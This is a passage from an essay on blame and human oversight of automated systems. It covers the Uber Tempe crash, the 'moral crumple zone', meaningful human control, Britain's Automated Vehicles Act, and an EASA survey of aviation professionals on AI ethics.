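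The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's own crossing as contributing factors. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera showed whether operators were watching the road, but Uber rarely checked the footage. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for a criminal case against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

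Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argues that someone in this position can become a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what went wrong. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

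The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly. Vasquez had a real duty to watch the road and probably could have saved Herzberg's life, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But she hadn't written the software, switched off the Volvo's brakes or removed the second operator. She was the only person a court punished, even though her job was designed in a way that predictably leads people to stop watching.

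### Removing the role or redesigning it

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, reviewed 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because an official can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and then to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works.

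That is a good test for vehicles. Uber's arrangement in Tempe would have failed it, since nobody had shown that one person could watch an automated car for hours. But Green's remedy doesn't support removing the supervisor either, because a company that did so would still have to justify using the machine.

When Uber resumed testing, it redesigned the operator's job by putting two operators in each car, monitoring them in real time and keeping the Volvo's emergency braking on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends similar measures for people who supervise AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on a computer. It recommends that systems make the person stop and think at important moments, that employers rotate staff before their attention fades, and that staff get regular practice to maintain their skills.

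How well this transfers depends on the time available. An AI agent can wait for approval before it deletes a file, with little harm from the delay, but a car can't wait for approval to brake. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* warns that leaving the hardest driving decisions to a person creates new hazards each time control passes between the person and the car. For an ordinary car owner, who may have two seconds to react, these findings support removing the role once the car is safe enough without it. An airline's second pilot is trained, has other work to do and often has several minutes to respond. Bainbridge's ironies are a reason to design that job carefully, but they don't show that it is useless.

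### Whether anyone is responsible

Even driverless cars that need no human help will sometimes kill people. When a human driver kills someone, the victim's family knows whom to blame, and a court can decide whether the blame is fair. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't fully predict or control what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame the makers, and the machines can't take the blame.

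When a bereaved family asks who is responsible, they may want compensation, an explanation, someone to punish, or assurance that the fault won't kill anyone else. A company can pay compensation and fix its software even if no individual did anything wrong. Punishment is the hardest of these to provide, and a public that wants it may accept punishing whoever was closest to the accident. A person blamed this way despite having had little control over the system is said to be in a "moral crumple zone".

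Having nobody to blame for an injury isn't always a problem. If a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a cyclist, nobody is at fault, and a decent society still compensates the cyclist. Having nobody to blame is more troubling when a company chose to put an automated car on the road, knew it would sometimes kill people, and arranged its work so that no one person made the decision.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to close it in 2018. They developed the idea of "meaningful human control", which began in debates about autonomous weapons, into two conditions:

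- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting, and to the facts that bear on them. A car should slow near a school because children matter and may run out, and should keep doing so when the street looks unfamiliar.
- **Tracing:** people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must understand what the system can do, and must accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

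Neither condition requires a person to hold the steering wheel. A driver who holds it but doesn't understand the automation can fail the second condition, and an engineer miles away might meet it.

| Case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver in an ordinary car | Usually met, through the driver | Met by the driver |
| Uber's test car in Tempe | Not met, since the design ignored people crossing away from a crossing | Doubtful, since the operator knew little of the design and its designers weren't watching the road |
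| Waymo's cars at stopped school buses | Not met there, though the cars do well around pedestrians in general | Possible, if whoever approved the software understood its limits |

A driverless taxi can therefore meet the tracking condition well in most traffic and badly in one kind of situation. To meet it better, the car must do more than obey the law. If a broken-down truck blocks the lane, a good driver may cross a solid line to pass it, because the reason for the line doesn't apply when the road is clear. A car that imitates human drivers will handle this better, but may also copy their bad habits. Engineers have to decide which human reasons the car should follow when the passenger's hurry, the rules and a cyclist's safety conflict.

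The tracing condition is harder to meet in a large company, where one team may know how the software fails while a manager who has never read the team's reports decides when to release it. The company could fix this by giving one senior engineer the evidence, the authority to refuse a release and public responsibility for approving it. A driverless taxi could then, in principle, satisfy both conditions. Without the power to refuse, the engineer would only be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for releases they could not stop.

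Different people can control different things, though some critics will say it stretches the word "control" too far to apply it to an engineer who can't stop the car from hitting anyone tonight. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. By that definition, a city could give up control of each car's steering and keep control of its streets if it could change the rules and get the cars to follow them. San Francisco had to ask Waymo to clear the roads during the 2025 power cut, which suggests that its control of the streets was weak.

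### Making the company liable

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves legal responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself from the person in the driving seat to a company. That person can't be prosecuted for what the car does while it is driving itself, but still has other duties, such as having insurance. If nobody on board has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government can fine the companies, make them correct a fault or withdraw the car's authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold safety information, and senior managers can be prosecuted for this.

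Under an earlier British law, from 2018, a victim such as an injured cyclist claims compensation from the car's insurer and doesn't have to prove that a neural network was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Sparrow and Howard see a good reason for this shift. All the cars that run the same software effectively have the same driver, so the people who wrote it are responsible for the whole fleet's crashes, ethically if not legally. The company can also prevent the next crash, which a passenger can't. The law also gives some protection to people who sit where Vasquez did, since they no longer take the blame for a design they didn't choose.

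Moving liability does not settle who is to blame. Suppose a driverless taxi fails to give way and kills a cyclist. A human driver who did the same could go to prison for causing death by careless driving. If the company had told regulators everything it knew, it might face a fine and an order to change the software, with no individual convicted. British courts can convict a company of manslaughter, but only for a gross failure in which senior managers played a substantial part.

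A company may also come to treat fines as a running cost. Cruise's $500,000 fine was tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the business, and losing its California permits hurt Cruise far more. The power to suspend a fleet is probably a better deterrent, and suspension also removes the danger. But the cyclist's family still wouldn't know whether anyone did wrong, so the law also needs an inquiry that can identify the decisions that led to a death, even when no one committed a crime.

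### What aviation professionals object to

Aviation workers have similar worries about responsibility, according to an EASA survey on the ethics of AI. In *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, Berlenga (2025) reports answers from 231 professionals who responded by January 2024. They read eight hypothetical cases, including a system that monitors a pilot's body for signs of overload and one that can break off a landing by itself, and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7.

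| Measure | Average out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Comfort | 4.58 |
| Acceptance | 4.34 |
| Trust | 4.28 |

All three are slightly above the midpoint of 4. In the lowest-rated case, AI replaces air traffic controllers, who then lose the skill to step in when it fails. Respondents rated their comfort with this case at 3.62 and were sure that they couldn't recover the situation by hand, which is Bainbridge's point. The highest-rated case involved assigning airport terminals to airlines, where no lives are at stake.

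Berlenga's summary says that two thirds of respondents rejected at least one case, but the report's own count is 171 of 231, or 74%. Either figure makes respondents sound more hostile to the cases than they were. If each respondent had a 16% chance of rejecting each case, independently of the others, about 75% would have rejected at least one of the eight. People who rejected one case were probably more likely to reject others, so the share who rejected a typical case is likely to be higher than 16%, but it could still be a minority.

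The reasons people gave are more useful for step 4. Of the 2,395 points EASA identified in their comments, 30% concerned the AI itself, including how well it performs, and 28% concerned its effects on people, such as threats to their jobs and uncertainty about accountability. Another 11% were about personal data, and 6% were specifically about danger to aviation safety. Better evidence of safety would address the concerns about aviation safety and some of those about the AI itself. It would do little to address privacy concerns, such as a pilot not wanting her employer to have her heart rate data.

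Some 39% of respondents said the organisation that deploys an AI system should be accountable when a person works with it, and only 6% said the person using it should be. Britain takes a similar approach to automated cars.

The sample limits how far these results generalize. EASA sent the survey to its own AI community and shared it online. Of those who replied, 76% worked directly with AI and 81% were men. None of the eight cases involved removing the pilots from an airliner. EASA says it plans further public consultation, and passengers may well answer differently.

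### Calls for a human in every loop

The European Cockpit Association and some writers would require human control whatever the evidence on safety. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes many US states as also holding that a person must keep control of automated vehicles, even after the federal Department of Transportation stopped assuming a human driver. The Pentagon's rule for weapons looks stricter because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but people can exercise some of that judgment when they design and test a weapon.

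Corrêa and Mönig (2024) make a more general demand in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*. Their first requirement is that developers build human oversight and control into AI systems, "particularly in critical or ethically sensitive situations". Driving is certainly critical, but the requirement isn't specific to any industry and leaves open whether a car needs a driver. Under it, developers must provide clear procedures for intervention, review and control. A robotaxi company with remote staff, crash reviews and the power to recall its fleet could claim to meet the requirement.

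If the requirement meant that a person must approve every critical action, it would forbid automatic emergency braking, which saves lives by acting without waiting for approval. Mitchell and colleagues make a better argument for supervising a system while it runs. They point out that developers can't list in advance everything a flexible AI agent might do, so testing alone won't find all its mistakes. Developers can't list everything that might happen in traffic either. But a human supervisor helps only if that person can notice a mistake and act in time, and Vasquez had the wheel in her hands for a fiftieth of a second.
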